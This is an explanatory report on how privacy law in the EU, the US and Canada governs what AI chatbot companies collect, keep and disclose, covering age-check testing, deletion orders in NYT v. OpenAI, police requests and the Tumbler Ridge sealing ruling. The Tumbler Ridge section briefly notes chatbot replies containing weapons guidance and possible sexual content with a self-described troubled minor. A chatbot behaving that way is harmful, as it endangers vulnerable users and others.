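The Commission has called its app "completely anonymous", as Tech Policy Press' *Europe's Age Verification Push Raises Privacy Issues Beyond Data Confidentiality* notes. Independent researchers could test this claim by trying to identify the app's users.

Testers could recruit 1,000 volunteers, give them the app through the normal process and ask each to open a test chatbot once during the following week. A separate team would then get all the records kept by the issuer, the app's servers and the chatbot, and try to match each visit to a name. Random matching would get about one visit right on average, and six or more right less than once in a thousand attempts. A much better score would show that the app did not keep its users anonymous as promised.

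The team should try this first with only the data from the proofs, then with times and IP addresses added. If the attempt succeeded only in the second round, the cryptography would be sound, but users would still need a way to hide their connection. Single-use credentials would probably fail in the first round if the issuer keeps its records. The team would have to test each country's app on both Android and iPhones, and repeat the test after major updates.

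They should also record everything the phone sends during a proof, since a properly designed app doesn't need to contact the issuer then. And they should confirm that the app people download matches the published code, which would be impossible in Denmark while part of that code stays secret.

Finally, a second group of testers should try to cheat by copying a credential to another phone, reusing an old proof, and using a 17-year-old's licence to pass as an adult, because an app that let everyone in could still pass every privacy test.

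## What does privacy law let a service collect, keep and hand over?

Even if an age check works perfectly, the chatbot company still holds whatever the user types next. If a user writes that she is planning to kill herself, different rules apply when the company collects her message, when it stores it and when someone else asks to see it. Those rules also depend on her age and where she lives.

### Collecting the message in Europe

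The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about anyone a company can identify, directly or indirectly. It usually covers account data, and it often covers logged-out chats too, because the company receives an IP address.

Under the data minimisation rule in Article 5, a company may collect only the data it needs for a stated purpose. To keep children out of sexual role-play, it needs to know that the woman is over 18 but not her date of birth. To call her next week, it needs her phone number. It could easily justify asking for the number after she accepts the offer of a call, but it would struggle to justify collecting every user's number in case they have a crisis one day.

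Article 9 is stricter and bans companies from using or storing data about health, sex life or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. The EU's Court of Justice interprets "health" broadly. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that an online order for a pharmacy-only medicine is health data even if the medicine needs no prescription. A message about suicide almost certainly counts as health data, and so would a "suicide risk" label that software attached to the woman's account.

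A company can often justify using ordinary data by its contract with the user, but the contract is not enough for health data, which requires a specific exception. The most obvious one for a chatbot is explicit consent. Getting it is awkward because the company can't know in advance who will mention suicide, and a user who types a message has not explicitly agreed to let the company store and analyse it.

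Another exception covers a person's "vital interests", which in practice means saving a life. For health data, it applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. If the woman stops replying after an overdose, the company can rely on this exception to give an ambulance her address. If she is still typing and refuses help, the company has a much weaker case for using it, although a lawyer could argue that someone in a severe crisis can't meaningfully consent or refuse. The exception covers only emergencies, so it wouldn't justify recording every user's location beforehand.

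Defenders of anonymous use can point to Article 11 of the GDPR. If a company doesn't need to identify users for its own purposes, it doesn't have to collect extra information merely to comply with the GDPR. If the woman was logged out when she used the chatbot, the company didn't have to track her in case she later asked for her chat to be deleted. But to have it deleted, she must supply something that identifies the chat. Article 11 also doesn't excuse a company from an age check that another law requires.

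The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted a statement on age checks in February 2025. The Board accepted that services may need age checks but said the checks should be proportionate to the risk and should not give companies another way to identify, locate, profile or track people. A service that needs to know only whether someone is above an age limit should normally learn nothing more.

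Privacy regulators can also punish a company for doing too little to check users' ages. In 2025, Italy's regulator fined Luka, the maker of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million, partly because Luka claimed to exclude minors but had no effective way of doing so.

### American law depends on who receives the message

If the woman told her doctor the same thing, the main American health-privacy law, HIPAA, would protect it. HIPAA covers health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and contractors that handle patients' data for them. A consumer chatbot company is usually none of these. A hospital's own chatbot may fall under HIPAA, but a test result loses that protection once a patient uploads it to an ordinary chatbot account.

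The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) covers some of the gap because it can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2023 it accused the online counselling service BetterHelp of giving clients' email addresses and other information to Facebook, Snapchat and other companies for advertising, after promising to keep their data private. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million. The FTC can also hold a chatbot company to its promises, but this protects users less if the company promises little.

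Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, requires consent to collect health data beyond what a company needs to provide the service the user asked for. It covers health information that software infers from other data, and it protects people a company knows only by an account number or other identifier. Residents can sue under it. A pseudonymous user in Seattle may therefore have stronger rights over a "suicide risk" label than a named user in a state without such a law.

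If the company actually knows that the user is 12, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) also applies. The company must notify a parent and get consent, and the parent can ask to see the information it holds about the child and have it deleted. This could endanger a girl who writes about a violent father, because he could ask to see what she wrote.

COPPA's rules let a company collect a child's and a parent's names and online contact details without prior consent to protect the child's safety, as long as it uses them for nothing else. The company must still make reasonable efforts to notify the parent, and this exception doesn't cover a long record of the child's conversations.

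It isn't clear when a chatbot company "actually knows" a child's age. If an employee reads "I'm 12", the company surely does. If only the model processes those words, the company might argue that nobody knew, even though the chatbot had adapted its reply to a 12-year-old. If that argument were accepted, companies would have another reason not to have staff review conversations.

COPPA also seemed to discourage age checks, because a company might have to collect an image of a child's face or a birth date before it could get a parent's consent. In February 2026 the FTC said it would not take action against general-audience services for collecting personal information solely to check age, if they met conditions such as deleting it promptly. If the check finds that a user is a child, the company still has all the duties that follow.

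### What Canadian law leaves unclear

Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, PIPEDA (2000), seems to protect at least some of what a chatbot infers about a user. Hayes, in *Designing Safer AI Chatbots*, argues that it excludes inferred data and so gives no protection to the psychological profiles that chatbots build from young people's conversations. The definition Hayes quotes, "information about an identifiable individual", doesn't mention inferences, but a label such as "probably suicidal" on someone's account looks like information about them. However, a company can dispute this, and a user might have to go to court to win the argument.

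Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026) would settle the question by expressly including inferences in the definition. It would also treat health information and anything about a child as sensitive. WeirFoulds' *Bill C-36 and the Future of Canada's Federal Private Sector Privacy Law* calls the change a notable expansion. The bill had reached second reading in the House of Commons, according to the Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act*.

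Existing law binds OpenAI. In May 2026, four Canadian regulators published the results of a joint investigation into the company in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *PIPEDA Findings #2026-002*. They concluded that OpenAI had collected too much personal information while developing ChatGPT and lacked valid consent, according to Daily Sabah's *Canadian probe finds ChatGPT maker OpenAI violated privacy laws*. They also found that Canadians had faced obstacles to correcting or deleting their data.

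### A deleted chat may still exist

New York will require companies to delete the information from an age check immediately, and Persona sets its own deadline of seven days. Conversations have no comparable deadline. Most privacy laws let users ask for deletion, but a company facing a lawsuit must keep anything that might be evidence.

These duties conflicted in *The New York Times v. OpenAI*, a copyright case. The newspaper argued that users might be deleting chats in which ChatGPT had reproduced its articles. In May 2025 a magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to stop erasing ChatGPT's output. OpenAI normally deletes a chat within 30 days of the user's request, but the order required it to keep even deleted and temporary chats indefinitely. OpenAI objected that this would make it abandon "long-standing privacy norms", and the district judge, Sidney Stein, immediately denied the objection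 (Belanger, 2025, *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*).

If the woman had written about suicide that June and then deleted the chat, it would have disappeared from her screen but stayed in OpenAI's storage. Wang ended the general duty to keep deleted chats on 9 October. But Willison (2025) notes that logs already saved under the order remained accessible, and that OpenAI still had to keep data from accounts the newspaper had flagged.

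The newspaper and other publishers also obtained a sample of 20 million chats. It covers December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out temporary, deleted and business chats, according to Anderson Kill, a law firm. Before handing over the sample, OpenAI had to remove details that identified users, and a strict confidentiality order limits who can read it.

OpenAI fought the order, arguing that users had "no opportunity to defend their information from disclosure" (filing quoted in *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*). By December, it was also objecting to a second order that gave the same chats to a group of authors (OpenAI, 2025). *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that Stein upheld production of the full sample on 5 January 2026. He distinguished ChatGPT users from people whose phones had been tapped, because the users "voluntarily submitted their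 communications" to OpenAI (Lee, 2026, Mondaq version). In March, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce tens of millions of logs (Schliep, 2026, *OpenAI Must Produce Chat Logs, Exec Diary In Copyright MDL*).

Some of those chats are certainly about suicide. OpenAI has estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts. If a similar share of the sampled chats do, the sample includes about 10,000 such chats. Removing names helps, but it may not hide who wrote a long and detailed chat. In 2006 the internet company AOL published users' searches with numbers in place of names, and reporters soon identified one user, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from her searches.

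The copyright lawyers have no interest in finding the woman, and the confidentiality order would make it risky for them to try. The greater danger is that the sample creates more copies that someone could leak. The case also shows that a company can't promise deletion unconditionally.

### When the police ask

Police in the United States can obtain user data from a chatbot company in three main ways. With a subpoena, which usually needs no judge's approval, they can get basic account details such as a name, email address and payment records. To read conversations, they generally need a search warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause. In an emergency, they can ask the company to hand over data voluntarily.

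Investigators can also use a conversation to identify the user. In October 2025, *Forbes* reported that investigators had used a warrant to ask OpenAI to identify a suspect from two harmless prompts the suspect had shared with an undercover agent.

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 lets an email provider give the contents of messages to a government body if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that there is no time to wait. The Act doesn't require the provider to do so. PIPEDA has a similar exception, but the company must promptly tell the person whose information it shared, if they are alive.

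OpenAI publishes counts of the requests it gets from governments. The 2026 figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, which lists only requests received.

| Type of request | Received, July–December 2025 | Data disclosed | Accounts affected | Received, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account details only | 224 | 146 | 307 | 620 |
| Contents of chats or files | 75 | 62 | 84 | 146 |
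| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 1 | 28 |

The table leaves out US national security requests, which companies may report only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 for the second half of 2025.

Requests for account contents nearly doubled between the two periods, and the other two types rose almost threefold. ChatGPT gained users more slowly, so police are probably learning to treat it as a source of evidence. But the numbers are still small. In late 2025, OpenAI disclosed the contents of 84 accounts, or about one for every ten million weekly users.

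OpenAI disclosed data in response to one of the ten emergency requests. The report gives no reasons for the other nine, but some may have been weak and others may have concerned accounts that OpenAI couldn't find. In the third quarter of 2026, the company made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement on its own initiative. A user who describes violent plans therefore seems more likely to come to police attention through OpenAI's reviewers than through an emergency request.

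Canada may make it easier for police to identify an account holder. Bill C-22 would let them compel a company to reveal a subscriber's identity if they have "reasonable grounds to suspect" a crime, a lower standard than the current one, according to Parliament Audit's *In a Single Day, the Lawful Access Bill Cleared Committee, Report Stage* (2026). The bill could also force some providers to retain metadata, which records when and how people communicate but not what they write. Geist (2026), in *Doubling Down on Metadata*, reports that a Senate committee added a requirement that measures be necessary and proportionate but rejected a proposal to limit retention to data that providers already collect. If the government applied the retention rules to chatbot companies, which is uncertain, a service designed to keep no logs might have to start keeping them.

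### No privilege for a chatbot

A therapist can usually refuse to testify about a patient. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the Supreme Court recognised this privilege in federal courts because people would speak less freely in therapy if a court could later expose what they said. The privilege covers licensed therapists and social workers. A chatbot has no licence, so a court can order the user or the company to produce the conversation, even if the user told the chatbot the same things they would tell a therapist.

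In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York ruled that attorney–client privilege did not protect a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude, partly because Claude is not a lawyer and its maker's privacy policy gave users no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. A court could easily apply the same reasoning to a claim that therapist–patient privilege protects someone's conversations with a chatbot.

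Sam Altman called for some form of "AI privilege" in 2025, arguing that people should be able to talk to ChatGPT as privately as to a doctor or lawyer. The historian Nils Gilman proposed such a privilege in *The New York Times* that November, with an exception modelled on the therapist's duty to warn.

The reasoning in *Jaffee* supports a privilege for chatbot conversations, since people also seem to tell chatbots more when they expect privacy. But a privilege would limit only what courts can demand. It wouldn't stop employees from reading a chat, hackers from stealing it or the company from volunteering it to the police. It might also protect the company. If Adam Raine's conversations had been privileged, his parents could probably have waived the privilege on his behalf, but the victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting would have had no right to waive the attacker's. A sensible law would therefore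 give the privilege to the user and stop the company from using it to hide its chatbot's replies.

### The Tumbler Ridge chats

In the lawsuits over the shooting, OpenAI asked the court to seal all of Jesse Van Rootselaar's conversations. On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, of the federal court in San Francisco, refused the blanket request. OpenAI had cited the Canadian police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act. The Canadian Press reports that Corley rejected all three arguments, noting that the police had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. She called such a request "particularly inappropriate" because the media had already published many of the exchanges.

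The order covers only complaints and briefs that discuss the chats, and Corley told the plaintiffs to file those documents publicly on 8 December. The complete logs could still be sealed on a later request, according to Bot Mutiny. Corley allowed redactions of practical guidance on making weapons and of references to other people, whom the plaintiffs described as living. She refused to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, because the chatbot's replies to someone who presented herself as a troubled minor are central to the case.

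The ruling is a poor guide to what would happen to the woman in the example. Van Rootselaar is dead, her crimes are of intense public interest, and nobody asserted a privacy interest in British Columbia. A living user could ask to appear under a pseudonym and would have a much better case for sealing.

Corley's ruling on the Stored Communications Act could matter more to ordinary users. She found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, or that the company couldn't consent to disclosure. This leaves open the possibility that the Act never covers chatbots, though she did not rule that. The Act has no exception for civil lawsuits, so an abusive husband in a custody case generally can't subpoena his wife's emails from her provider. He has to demand them from her, which gives her a chance to object. If the Act doesn't cover chatbots, he could try to get her chatbot conversations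 from the company instead. The company could also more freely give chats to the police when there was no emergency, although the Constitution would probably still require a warrant if the police demanded them.

### Do privacy law and child-safety law conflict?

They conflict less over age checks than over watching what people write.

| Safety measure | Privacy rule | Can a company obey both? |
|---|---|---|
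| Checking that a user is an adult | Data minimisation | Yes, by keeping only the answer |
| Calling a user after a crisis | Data minimisation | Yes, by asking only users who want a call |
| Keeping a child's chats after a death | Deletion rights | Usually, if a law requires it and the company keeps only those chats |
| Scanning every chat for suicide risk | The GDPR's ban on using health data | Only if an exception applies |
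| Telling a parent about a suicidal teenager | The teenager's own privacy rights | Depends on the country and on the teenager's age and consent |

A company that deletes the proof of age, as the first row requires, must still convince a regulator that it checked. It can do so by recording the date, method and result of the check before deleting the document or photograph. Regulators could remove the remaining doubt by saying that such a record is enough.

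Facebook left the EU out of its scanning for suicidal posts because of the region's privacy rules. As a result, the company did not assess the mental health of people there without asking them, but some may have missed help they would have wanted.

Legislators can resolve this conflict. The GDPR lets countries permit the use of health data for reasons of substantial public interest. Britain, which kept most of the GDPR after leaving the EU, lets organisations use such data without consent when this is necessary to protect children or at-risk adults from harm, for example if asking for consent would defeat the purpose. A similar rule elsewhere could let a chatbot company scan conversations for signs of danger but bar it from using the results for advertising or training. Without such a rule, a company in the EU has to ask for explicit consent or defend a broad reading of the emergency exception.

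It is harder to set a general rule for alerts to parents. Under the GDPR, information about a 15-year-old's suicidal thoughts is her own health data, and a parent doesn't automatically have a right to it. If she agreed to link her account to a parent's, the company has a better case for sending an alert, but a regulator could still question whether she agreed freely if her parents had made linking a condition of having a phone. An alert is easier to defend if it doesn't include a transcript.

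Canada plans to have one regulator oversee both chatbot safety and privacy. Bill C-34 would require chatbot companies to have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). *Bill C-36 and Canadian Privacy Reform* (Gittens, Promislow and colleagues, 2026) explains that the same new commission would enforce this law and the new privacy law, and that privacy fines could reach C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater. Companies would then be less likely to get contradictory orders from two agencies, but the commission might neglect whichever subject attracted less political attention.

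British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating OpenAI in connection with the Tumbler Ridge shooting. In October the company asked the province's Supreme Court to review an order to produce certain documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). If OpenAI wins, the commissioner may have to judge how the company handled Van Rootselaar's data without seeing all the records.
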